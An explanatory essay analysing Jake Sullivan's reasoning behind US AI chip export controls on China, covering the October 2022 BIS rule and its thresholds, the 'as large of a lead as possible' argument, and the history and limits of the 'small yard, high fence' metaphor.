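# Jake Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" and "small yard, high fence": the reasoning behind US AI chip controls on China

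## The speeches and the October 2022 chip controls

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's National Security Advisor from January 2021 to January 2025, summed up American policy on selling advanced technology to China in two phrases. In a speech on 16 September 2022, he said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. On 7 October, the US Commerce Department announced that selling the best AI chips, or certain tools for making advanced chips, to China would require a licence. In a speech on 12 October, Sullivan said that the government was now putting "small yard, high fence" into practice, which meant restricting only a few technologies, but strictly. He used the yard and fence image again on 27 April 2023 in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

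A National Security Advisor coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president but does not write trade rules, so Sullivan's job was to set the direction. In ChinaTalk's interview *Jake Sullivan*, he recalled thinking it was his responsibility to play a central role in designing and carrying out the administration's China strategy. He had earlier advised Biden when Biden was vice president and worked at the State Department under Hillary Clinton, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. The magazine calls his policy "the Sullivan doctrine", a label Sullivan does not use himself.

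### Chips, compute and who makes them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. Exporters may be granted a licence, so a control is not always a ban. The outcome depends largely on the standard officials apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

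Chips are generally smaller than a postage stamp and hold billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Training an AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work because it does many multiplications at once. The amount of calculation available to a developer, usually called compute, depends mainly on how many such chips it has and how good they are.

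A large model needs far more computing power than one chip provides, so developers connect many chips and split the work among them. The chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves fast processors idle. NVIDIA (2020), the leading American designer of AI chips, said in marketing its A100 servers that spreading work over several GPUs "requires extremely fast movement of data". BIS would therefore base its test on both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

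The United States could consider denying China these chips because so few countries make them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many of the inputs. American firms such as NVIDIA design the chips, and factories (fabs) in Taiwan make most of them. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, put Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 percent in 2022. The fabs depend on machines from a handful of suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government blocks their sale to China. That alone should "in principle" keep China from making two- and three-nanometre chips, according to *Balancing the Ledger* from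 CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform, so whoever controls it can deny the product to others.

### The speech of 16 September 2022

The government had already started restricting NVIDIA's chip sales to China when Sullivan gave a rationale for such controls in his September speech. On 26 August 2022 it told NVIDIA that the company needed a licence to sell the A100, or its successor the H100, to China. The order also covered any future NVIDIA chip that matched the A100 on both calculating speed and chip-to-chip speed. Officials softened the order within days, letting NVIDIA continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100 and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the company's securities filings on the episode.

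Sullivan was speaking to SCSP, a think tank that had just published a report on technological competition with China. In the report's introduction, SCSP judged that the United States had only "a small lead" in AI and that China was catching up quickly. In the prepared text released by the White House, Sullivan set out a technology strategy with four pillars: investing in science and industry, attracting scientific talent, protecting technological advantages, and working with allies. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most. He discussed chips at some length under investment, because Congress had just voted $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

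Sullivan devoted five short paragraphs to export controls, which came under the third pillar, protection, along with the screening of foreign investment, cybersecurity and patents. He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that circumstances no longer allowed this. He called some technologies foundational, meaning that progress in many others depends on them. These include advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips, which store data. He therefore argued that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

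Russia was the only rival Sullivan named in those five paragraphs, though few listeners can have doubted that he had China in mind. He said the restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could go beyond prevention, imposing costs on an adversary and wearing down its forces over time.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect immediately, those on help from Americans on 12 October, and those on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Citing urgency, BIS did not consult the public on the equipment limits beforehand, but it took comments afterwards.

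BIS gave military and humanitarian reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. BIS also pointed to civil-military fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, which makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. This helps explain why the main controls cover the whole country and not only a list of military buyers.

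**AI chips.** An exporter needs a licence to send a chip to China if the chip meets both of two conditions. First, the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, must be 4,800 or more. The rule accounts for bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. For example, hardware that handles 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second can typically handle 600 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to 4,800. Second, the chip must be able to exchange data with other chips (not counting ordinary working memory) at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding up both directions over all its connections. Computers and circuit boards containing such a chip also need a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial.

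NVIDIA's A100 shows how this works. BIS tells exporters to use the highest figures that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so the data sheet is the right place to look. NVIDIA (2021) gives 624 trillion operations a second for 8-bit whole numbers and 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers with a decimal point. A NVIDIA data sheet with a longer table adds 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. The sums agree:

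- 8 bits × 624 = 4,992
- 16 bits × 312 = 4,992
- 4 bits × 1,248 = 4,992

The A100 scores 4,992, about 4 percent over the limit of 4,800. NVIDIA also advertises figures twice as high, which would give 9,984, for models in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them, but BIS counts only the "dense" case, in which the chip skips nothing. NVIDIA lists the A100's connection speed as 600 gigabytes a second over NVLink, its system for joining GPUs, which is exactly the limit. The A100 therefore meets both conditions and needs a licence.

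This fit was probably deliberate, since the August order had used the A100 as its benchmark. But a chip had to meet both conditions to fall under the chip control, so one with the A100's full computing power and a link of 599 gigabytes a second would not have been covered. BIS rewrote the test a year later.

The controls also cover some chips that fall well short of 4,800. An exporter needs a licence for any chip or computer component in several listed categories if they know it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and the space is equivalent to 6,400 square feet of floor under a ceiling of six and a half feet.) At NVIDIA's best 64-bit figure for the A100,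 19.5 trillion calculations a second, it would take about 5,100 of the chips to reach 100 petaflops.

**Chipmaking.** Denying China the chips would achieve little for long if Chinese factories could make equivalents, so much of the rule concerns production. BIS listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment, machines that lay down extremely thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten on a wafer, and required a licence for any of them going to China. It then added a much wider control that depends on the destination. Sellers need a licence for any item at all that falls under US export rules, down to an ordinary spare part, if they know that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that makes any of the following:

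- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the surface of the chip where older ones lie flat;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less (half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features);
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

A seller who does not know what the fab makes still needs a licence for a narrower set of goods, mainly chipmaking equipment, materials, software and know-how. Items for developing or building chipmaking equipment inside China also need a licence, a requirement meant to stop Chinese toolmakers from replacing restricted imports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), licence applications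 for Chinese-owned fabs would face a presumption of denial, while officials would review those for multinational-owned fabs in China case by case.

The law lets BIS restrict what "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) do when their work could support weapons of mass destruction or a few other ends. BIS used that power to declare that supporting an advanced Chinese fab could count as such work. An American engineer now needed a licence to service equipment in such a fab, or to arrange a delivery of equipment to it from a third country, even if the equipment contained nothing American.

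These controls alone would have left a large gap, because the chips come mostly from Taiwan. BIS closed it with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export rules to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. For example, if a Shanghai company designs a chip above both thresholds, it might order the chip from a Taiwanese fab that knows the chips are going to China. Like practically every advanced fab, the Taiwanese one uses American machines or machines built with American technology. It therefore needs a US licence to ship the chips to the Shanghai company, even though that company designed them.

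The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote three versions of this rule. The first covers advanced chips and the computers containing them, whoever in China is buying. The second covers goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The third covers a broader range of goods and applies to 28 named organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The bureau explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so ordinary controls would miss them.

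One concession allowed companies from outside China and certain other restricted countries to keep assembling and testing advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023. The agency expected only a modest increase in paperwork, about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers. That figure is a poor measure of the controls' effect, though, because a company that expects a refusal may not bother to apply.

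### Georgetown and Brookings

Sullivan spoke at Georgetown University on 12 October, the day the limits on American help took effect. The occasion was the administration's new National Security Strategy, and most of the speech concerned Russia's war in Ukraine, alliances, climate change and the general contest with China. The White House text (2022) has four short paragraphs on the new controls, which Sullivan called "carefully tailored". He said people had been citing the term "small yard, high fence" at think tanks and universities for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." The yard is the set of restricted technologies, and the fence is how strictly they are restricted. Sullivan said that chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard and that the fence had to be high.

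Lawyers who had to advise companies on the rules considered them far from small. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described a "new approach to technology containment" and "a sweeping change". At a public briefing on 13 October, the day after Sullivan's Georgetown speech, BIS tied the controls to his September remarks and the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Within two days, the administration had explained the same rule with two different ideas, one about how far ahead to stay and the other about how little to restrict.

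By his Brookings speech in April 2023, Sullivan was emphasizing the "small yard, high fence" idea. Most of the speech was about economics, including the decline of American manufacturing, public investment, the limits of traditional trade deals, and finance for poorer countries. He discussed technology controls in a few paragraphs near the end. According to the White House transcript, he rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and said the measures covered "a narrow slice of technology". He said they were meant to protect the military balance, not to decouple the two economies by broadly cutting trade and investment, and noted that trade with China had set a record the year before. He did not repeat the phrase "as large of a lead as possible" at Brookings or at Georgetown.

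## "As large of a lead as possible": the argument and its premises

Sullivan may have stopped using the phrase, but he still defended the idea after leaving office. He told The Wire China the theory was that the United States should not "just go one generation behind" in what it was willing to sell.

Sullivan's aim was to make the US lead over China as large as possible, so a one-month lead in chips would not have met his standard. The older sliding scale aimed to keep the gap at a fixed size. As American chips improved, the best chip China could buy improved too, but it stayed a couple of generations behind.

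As an invented example, suppose the best American chip doubles in performance every two years, and each doubling counts as a generation. Under the sliding scale, a rival may buy chips two generations old, while under a fixed threshold it may not buy any chip that scores above 4, however good American chips become. The rival also makes its own chips, which start far behind but improve at the same pace.

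| Year | Best US chip | Gap under the sliding scale | Gap under a fixed threshold, imports only | Rival's own best chip | Gap under a fixed threshold, imports or own chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4× | 4× | 1 | 4× |
| 2 | 32 | 4× | 8× | 2 | 8× |
| 4 | 64 | 4× | 16× | 4 | 16× |
| 6 | 128 | 4× | 32× | 8 | 16× |
| 8 | 256 | 4× | 64× | 16 | 16× |

The two policies produce the same gap at first, and the fixed threshold produces a larger one only over time. The threshold stops working once the rival's own chips are better than the ones it may import (year 4 in the table). After that, the gap depends on how good the rival's factories are, which is why the October 2022 rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The table compares single chips, but a rival could close some of the gap by buying more of the weaker ones.

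President Donald Trump's later decision to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to China shows how much the approaches differ. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) media briefing, a speaker described the H200 as the best chip of NVIDIA's previous generation and nine times over the export control limit. Because the chip is only one generation behind, even a sliding scale of "a couple of generations" would have excluded it.

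Sullivan did not want to cut China off completely, which he told ChinaTalk would have provoked dramatic retaliation. He also wanted a threshold below which the government would leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and he needed allies and American companies to cooperate. So "possible" depends on what China, the allies and the industry would tolerate, as well as on what is technically feasible. Sullivan did not put a number on the lead in the September speech.

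In the same speech, Sullivan also argued that controls can hurt an adversary, as they had hurt Russia. According to the White House text, restrictions had forced Russia to use "chips from dishwashers in its military equipment". Sullivan said governments had to make such controls robust, durable and comprehensive for this to work. This argument differs from the one for keeping a lead, which only requires a rival to advance more slowly. The dishwasher example is also ambiguous, since it suggests that the restrictions hurt Russia but didn't stop it from finding chips. And Russia faced sweeping restrictions during a war, so it is weak evidence for what a narrow set of controls would do to China.

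### Are chips and AI foundational to military power?

Sullivan's case for the lead rests on five premises, and the first is that advanced chips and AI underpin military and intelligence power. He argued this most fully to officers at the National Defense University in October 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said AI was already changing military logistics and the search for weaknesses in computer networks. He used biology to illustrate what might come next. By 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work on a single one. By 2022, Google DeepMind had used AI to predict the structures of hundreds of millions. Sullivan asked his audience to imagine that pace in rocketry, stealth or nuclear physics.

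In 2025 Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, pressed Sullivan on this argument about the future, observing that people in recent wars were still steering drones with wires and game controllers. Sullivan replied that Ukraine offered "glimpses of the future", including drones with some AI on board, and that intelligence, logistics and command would change too.

Labenz also objected that the premise justifies too much. He said defenders of the controls first wanted to deny China cutting-edge military applications, then frontier models, and by 2025 merely hoped that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers. If AI is useful for nearly everything, restricting it for military reasons also restricts nearly everything. Sullivan answered that some military uses are specific, such as a part in a weapons system, while others are general, such as a very powerful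 AI that helps with all intelligence work. He saw no reason to give a competitor the input in either case. He conceded that large language models had changed his administration's view of what needed restricting.

### Does compute decide who leads in AI?

Sullivan told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, his team was convinced that compute was central to an advantage in AI. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), he called compute the "single most important ingredient". He said China has plenty of electricity, talent and data but lacks advanced chips.

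However, better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put many AI tests on a single scale, compared the results with the compute used to train each model, and found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rougher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for developers matching a level that others have already reached, based only on the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025. It also cites an earlier estimate of about three times a year for 2012 to 2023.

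These rates can be turned into a length of time. Suppose the United States has ten times as much training compute as China, both use the same algorithms, and neither adds any chips. The number of years China needs to reach today's American level is then the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain:

- at 3 times a year, about 25 months;
- at 6 times a year, about 15 months;
- at 16 times a year, about 10 months;
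- at 60 times a year, about 7 months.

A tenfold advantage in compute therefore gives the United States a lead of between half a year and two years. The lead would be longer if American developers kept their best methods secret.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. If that is about right, the developer with the biggest training run might not have the best model.

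Compute could still decide who leads if researchers need it to discover better algorithms, because they have to test ideas by training models. The same post lists compute for experiments among the things that produce algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in its forecasting model that slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, so the model can't be used to prove the link.

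Developers also need chips to run a finished model for its users. Sullivan made this point in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (2026), where he said a shortage of chips had kept Chinese companies from building data centres abroad.

The premise still holds, but in a less obvious form. The size of the largest training run is at best a rough guide to who leads. The total stock of chips probably matters more, because it limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many people can use the resulting models.

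### Does a lead bring lasting security?

Sullivan himself has been blunt about the limits of being first. In the 2024 speech he warned that the United States could have the best AI models and still lose because "we didn't put it on the field". He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that China's armed forces were better placed than the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly and at scale, and that he expected no end state in which one side simply wins. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published as he left office, he said that Trump should try to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a global AI framework. His Foreign Affairs essay *The Tech High Ground* (2026) rejects the image of a race to a finish line and argues that the United States must also manufacture and deploy what it invents.

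A lead may not last long either. On PBS, Sullivan described distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a more advanced one. American labs had told him that Chinese companies could test a newly released American model and soon come fairly close to matching it. Adam Segal of CFR argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. If bigger models keep getting predictably better, superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) could be three to five years away, which would transform the contest.

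Sullivan's reply is more modest than the slogan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that being ahead at the frontier helps with weapons, intelligence and economic pressure on other countries. He said China had caught up in some military technologies, but the United States had not handed it the jet engine or the hypersonic missile. This is a good reason for a country not to shorten its own lead, but a weaker reason to make the lead as large as possible, because each further step has downsides and the benefit may last only months.

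Labenz also asked whether pursuing dominance would start an arms race, since nobody can inspect a data centre from space the way they can a missile silo. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound "a little evasive". He preferred to leave the question of dominance open for now, keep talking to Beijing, and make sure that no country gets so far ahead that it can put the United States at risk with no possible response. A Chinese official could object to a very large American lead on the same grounds.

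### Could the United States sell chips for civilian use only?

Sullivan thinks it is impractical to sell chips to China's hospitals and game studios while refusing them to its armed forces, because of civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy that BIS also cited in its rule. He told The Cognitive Revolution that China's technology companies have deep ties to its military, and that a licence limited to one purpose could not be meaningfully enforced.

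This reasoning has a downside for Chinese civilians. Labenz asked whether an ordinary person in China might fairly conclude that the United States was trying to deny them an AI doctor. "Absolutely not," Sullivan said, adding that he did not believe the controls would have that effect. He did not explain why. Perhaps medical AI needs fewer or older chips than frontier research does, but if compute matters as much as he says, a shortage should affect hospitals too.

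The premise is also less specific to China than it sounds, because both governments want their armed forces to use commercial AI. In his 2024 speech, Sullivan urged American agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to start using the most advanced systems soon after their development. His argument about the chips themselves is stronger, since a GPU that trains a medical model one week can run a military simulation the next, and an American inspector would have little chance of finding out.

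### Can American companies afford the lost sales?

Sullivan cites NVIDIA as evidence. He told The Verge that the company objected in 2022 that losing A100 and H100 sales to China would cost it a lot of money. He recalled that investors valued it at less than $400 billion then. About three years later it was worth several trillion, because demand outside China had grown so much.

The example shows that NVIDIA survived the controls comfortably, but not what they cost the company, since it would have grown in the AI boom with or without Chinese customers. NVIDIA also didn't lose the Chinese market all at once. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the company got around the first rule by slowing the connection between its chips, and that the government had to rewrite the test. One chip designer's experience during a boom is also weak evidence of how the controls affected the makers of chipmaking equipment,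 whose sales the same rule restricted.

According to Sullivan, critics answer that American firms need Chinese revenue to keep growing. He told The Verge that NVIDIA is particularly worried because Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips and may buy fewer of NVIDIA's. He said he could see the logic of replacing those sales with sales to China, but doubted that it would work even for NVIDIA. He cited Tesla, which entered the Chinese market hoping for a billion customers and met Chinese competitors whose electric cars went on to surpass American ones. On this view, selling chips to China would bring in orders now but help create a stronger competitor later. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about chips based on what happened with cars, and Sullivan acknowledged that he could not forecast exactly what would happen.

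### The 2022 exercise

Sullivan tried to test his strategy against different futures while in office. In 2022 he started a planning process to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task better, faster or more cheaply than a person. He described it in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025). The process brought together officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. They met in the White House Situation Room, where they tried to anticipate each country's moves and played them against each other to see how the race to AGI might unfold.

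The details remain classified, so Sullivan's account is the only one available. He told The Verge that in every scenario, the export controls stayed in place. "I confess that we did not factor in the possibility" of a rollback, he said, and he acknowledged that this might have been a failure of imagination. He had expected continuity because the first Trump administration had restricted technology sales to China.

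This was a serious weakness, because a fixed threshold takes years to produce its full benefit. In the illustration above, it does no better than the sliding scale on the first day and reaches a sixteenfold gap only in year 4. A government that raises the threshold in year 3 gives up most of the benefit after its companies have borne much of the cost.

### Eight possible worlds

After leaving office, Sullivan returned to the problem with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs that January, argue that most advice on AI policy rests on hidden assumptions about the future. In the full text, which Kritik Bakış reprinted, they ask three questions:

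1. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", impressive in some areas but weak in others, and limited at least for a while?
2. Will it be easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to copy and spread what others invent?

Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight worlds. The table's last column summarizes what the essay implies about the value of a lead and of chip controls.

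| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Value of a lead and of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Even a narrow lead could be decisive; controls as tight as officials can enforce |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the frontier and must secure and manage its lead |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Any lead is short; controls buy time, or are useless if China has good chips of its own |
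| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief window in which to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Controls slow China, but must not hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead, with time to work on safety |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Controls help less and in extreme cases could do harm |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Spreading American systems matters more than leading |

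A lead matters most in the first two worlds and least in the last two. In World One, being slightly ahead might be enough, so the best reason to want a large lead is that it leaves room for caution. Sullivan and Feldman make a similar point about World Two, where a large lead would let the United States slow its own frontier development until safety work caught up. A country with a rival a few weeks behind could hardly do that.

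Much therefore depends on whether catching up is hard, and Sullivan does not claim to know. He told PBS that the heads of major American AI labs believe they are living in World One, but he also called rapid imitation "a totally credible scenario". The estimates of algorithmic progress above suggest that catching up is fairly easy, at least for a rival with the same methods and a tenth of the compute. The essay notes that tightening export controls makes catching up harder and loosening them makes it easier.

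Sullivan and Feldman don't assign probabilities to the eight worlds. They advise officials to choose the one they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. In 2022, Sullivan said unconditionally that the United States "must" maintain as large a lead as possible, but by the logic of his later essay, how much the country should sacrifice for that lead depends on which world it is in.

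## "Small yard, high fence": where the boundary runs

With "small yard, high fence", Sullivan promised to limit that sacrifice. If the government restricts only a few technologies, ordinary trade with China can continue. How much this limits the sacrifice depends on which technologies fall inside the yard, and Sullivan described that boundary several times in slightly different ways.

### Before Sullivan

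The image goes back at least to 20 April 2010, when Robert Gates, President Barack Obama's defence secretary, proposed an overhaul of American export controls. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". In 1982, his job at the CIA had included tracking forbidden transfers of American technology, and the list was so long that his staff wasted time on things "you could buy at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. By 2010, officials were reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent of them. Gates wanted to approve those cases with little scrutiny and concentrate on the "crown jewels", especially technologies that no foreign company or government could duplicate. He also wanted to loosen controls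 on items as they became less sensitive.

Gates mentioned walls but not a yard. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, issued the same day, gives the goal as "to build high walls around a smaller yard". Fox Business' *Obama Fleshes Out Plan to Revamp Export Controls* later attributed almost the same words to Gates.

The modern wording appears in a 2018 Foreign Affairs essay by think-tank researchers Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, which Majalla magazine reprinted as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. They credited "small yard, high fence" to Gates and explained it as being selective about which technologies to protect but aggressive in protecting them. Other sources credit Sacks, including *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), which cites her work from 2019.

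Laskai and Sacks were arguing against the first Trump administration, which they thought was trying to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. They pointed out that chip companies such as Qualcomm and Intel made substantial profits in China and spent much of that money on research. Gates had used the image to argue for shortening the list of controls, and Laskai and Sacks used it to oppose adding to the list. But Sullivan used it in October 2022 to describe sweeping new restrictions on the chip industry. The phrase sounds moderate partly because of these earlier uses.

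### What belongs inside

At Georgetown, Sullivan put chokepoints for foundational technologies inside the yard. In April 2023 he set a military test for export controls, promising that they would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance", according to the White House transcript. The two tests can cover different technologies. For example, a chipmaking machine may be a chokepoint but have no direct military use, while a special missile coating might matter a great deal to an army and to nobody else.

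He offered a more careful version when he returned to Brookings in October 2024. In the transcript from the White House, he said that officials asked themselves at least four questions about a possible control:

1. Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
2. Does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hard to erase, or is it behind and vulnerable to coercion?
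3. Can competitors quickly get a substitute, either by making it themselves or by buying it from a third country?
4. How broad a coalition could the United States build and keep together around the control?

Only the first question is about how much the technology matters to security. The others are mostly about whether a control would work, and their answers can change. If China learns to make a good enough substitute, the US could remove a technology from the yard even though it is just as dangerous as before. Sullivan added that the administration was not looking to expand the yard "needlessly", which leaves room to expand it if the administration sees a need.

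### Four hard cases

Sullivan told The Wire China that the United States still allowed China to buy many kinds of chips for gaming and electronics. But a gaming chip is usually a GPU, the same kind of processor that trains AI models, and Sullivan argues that nobody can enforce a licence limited to one purpose. If so, a gaming chip is safe to sell only when it is too weak, or too poorly connected to other chips, to be much use in a data centre. Gaming chips keep improving, so they can eventually exceed a fixed limit. In October 2023, BIS's revised rule covered NVIDIA's best gaming card, the RTX 4090.

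BIS tried to spare most civilian products. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes a "gray zone" of chips that companies could export after notifying the government, and reports that chips meant for non-military uses would mostly need no licence. Sullivan's criterion is therefore enough to classify a weak gaming chip but not a strong one, so BIS had to rely partly on what a chip was for.

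NVIDIA's A800 shows a problem with the October 2022 rule's numerical limit, not with the principle behind it. The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip connection slowed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, which took it outside the rule without reducing its computing power. If the A100 belongs in the yard, so does a chip that can train the same models somewhat more slowly. The rule didn't cover the A800 because exporters need an exact limit, and NVIDIA could design a chip to fall just below it.

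A year later BIS dropped the connection speed from the test, so the A800's computing score of 4,992 was enough to restrict it. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing score divided by its area. Sidley's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop companies from replacing a restricted chip with many weaker ones. If a designer split a chip that scores 4,800 into three equal pieces, each would score 1,600, far below the original limit, but its density would be the same because it would also have a third of the area.

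Chipmaking equipment is a clear chokepoint, but its effect on the military balance is less direct, because the same machine can help make chips for phones or missiles. BIS also set the limit lower than one might expect from Sullivan's description of the yard as "exquisite high-end technologies". In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a 2026 Asia Society essay, the technology consultant Paul Triolo objects that nobody in the industry considered 16- or 14-nanometre chips advanced even in 2022, when the leaders were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones.

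Triolo also says that memory chips are easier to make than logic chips and do not need the most advanced lithography. In his view, each Chinese factory that cannot buy foreign tools becomes a place where Chinese toolmakers can improve their own. If he is right, no answer to Sullivan's question about substitutes will last in the case of equipment, because the control itself encourages China to develop substitutes.

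The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. It capped sales of advanced AI chips to much of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The chips were mostly already under export controls, but the rule changed which buyers faced restrictions. The "small yard, high fence" metaphor covers how many technologies to restrict and how strictly, but not for whom. In April 2023, Sullivan had said that the controls were aimed at "a small number of countries intent on challenging us militarily" and not at emerging economies.

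Sullivan gave reasons for such limits in 2025, when Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution asked him about Trump's agreements to supply chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He supported the sales if the buyers met security standards that would keep the chips from reaching China, a condition that fits the military test. But he also wanted to limit the number of chips, so that the United States would not come to depend on the Middle East for compute as it once had for oil. This may be a good reason for a cap, but it concerns where the AI industry should be located, which neither of Sullivan's tests for the yard covers.

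### Did the yard grow?

By late 2023, critics and lawyers were using the metaphor against the administration. The law firm Arnold & Porter titled its note on that October's rules *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and in December CSET published *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence*. According to CSET, BIS worried about chips that could train frontier models for uses such as unmanned combat systems and automatic target recognition. The stated purpose of the controls was still military, but BIS now thought more chips could serve military purposes.

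The changes weren't all of one kind, though:

| Date | Change | Bigger yard or higher fence? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | New chip test catches the A800 | Higher fence: closes a gap around a technology already inside |
| October 2023 | New chip test catches some weaker chips | Bigger yard |
| October 2023 | Licences required for 43 more countries | Higher fence, if the aim is to stop resale to China |
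| October 2023 | Dozens more technologies and materials for making chips | Bigger yard |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Bigger yard, though the memory is a part of AI chips |
| December 2024 | 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and software tools | Bigger yard |
| January 2025 | Caps on chip sales to much of the world | Neither, except where the aim is to stop resale |

The December 2024 package of export controls restricted high-bandwidth memory, which moves data in and out of an AI processor much faster than ordinary memory does. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* called the package "a bombshell". The memory control shows how one restriction leads to another, because the earlier rules had concentrated on processors and Chinese firms could still buy huge quantities of the memory that AI processors need.

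Geoffrey Gertz, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, wrote that month that the strategy's goals were "inherently in conflict". His New York Times essay *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (CNAS, 2024) argued that the administration wanted to change the technology contest fundamentally without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short of both goals. He expected Trump to use the same tools at full force. Trump did add dozens of Chinese firms to the government's trade blacklist in 2025, but later loosened the controls on AI chips by allowing sales of the H20 and H200.

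Triolo complains that the government never defined "advanced". He argues that the yard expands by itself when technology moves on and the definition stays the same. His argument is persuasive for chips, as the gaming cards show, but less so when he says that the yard came to cover entire supply chains for medicines, wind turbines and batteries. Sullivan did name biotechnology and clean energy as technologies that mattered, but calling a field important doesn't impose a licence requirement on everything in it.

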